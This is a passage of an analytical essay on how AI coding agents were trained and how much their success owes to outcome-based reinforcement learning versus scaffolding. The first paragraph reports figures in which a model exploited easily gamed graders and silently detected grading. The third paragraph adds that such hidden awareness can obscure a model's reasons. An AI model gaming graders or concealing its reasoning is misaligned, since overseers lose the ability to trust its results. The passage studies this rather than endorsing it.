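The evidence for Claude is less direct. In June 2026, Anthropic published a system card, a technical report on a model's abilities and risks, for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. According to a summary by the firm Digital Applied (2026), it discusses training episodes in coding environments that grade the model's work. Where the grader was easy to exploit, about 24% of episodes showed hidden signs that the model knew it was being graded, and in 6% the model actively exploited this. Training of this kind rewards results, but the summary doesn't establish how much of it took place inside Claude Code.

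Gundlach and colleagues found that Claude models did exceptionally well in Claude Code on one of their tests. They speculate that this may be because Anthropic could train Claude in Claude Code and adjust each to suit the other, which outsiders could not easily copy. METR states that Codex and Claude Code have been "explicitly optimized for their respective model families", but this is about the design of the software and doesn't establish how the companies trained the models.

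Habryka was therefore right about the direction of development when he predicted, in the discussion of *Thoughts on sharing information about language model capabilities*, more end-to-end reinforcement learning in complicated environments. He also suggested a bet on how far models' abilities would come from transparent decomposition and simple interfaces that people can understand. That bet would be harder to settle. Today's agents keep to-do lists, type ordinary commands and give subagents written instructions, much as Christiano expected. But if a model can detect that it is being graded without writing this down, people can understand each of its actions and still miss some of the reasons for them.

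The success of these agents doesn't show how far imitation alone could have gone, because no company has published an agent built with the same money, computing power and engineering effort but without outcome training. Most agents also learned from demonstrations first, and the finished product alone isn't enough to tell how much each stage contributed.

The scaffold comparisons have a related weakness, because the leading models in them had already been trained with reinforcement learning. If Opus 5.5 does as well with a bare command line as with Claude Code, elaborate scaffolding may be useless, or the model may have learned to plan and check its work without being told to. A model trained only on human demonstrations might gain far more from a good scaffold, or it might struggle to use one, as Qwen2.5-Coder did with SWE-agent.
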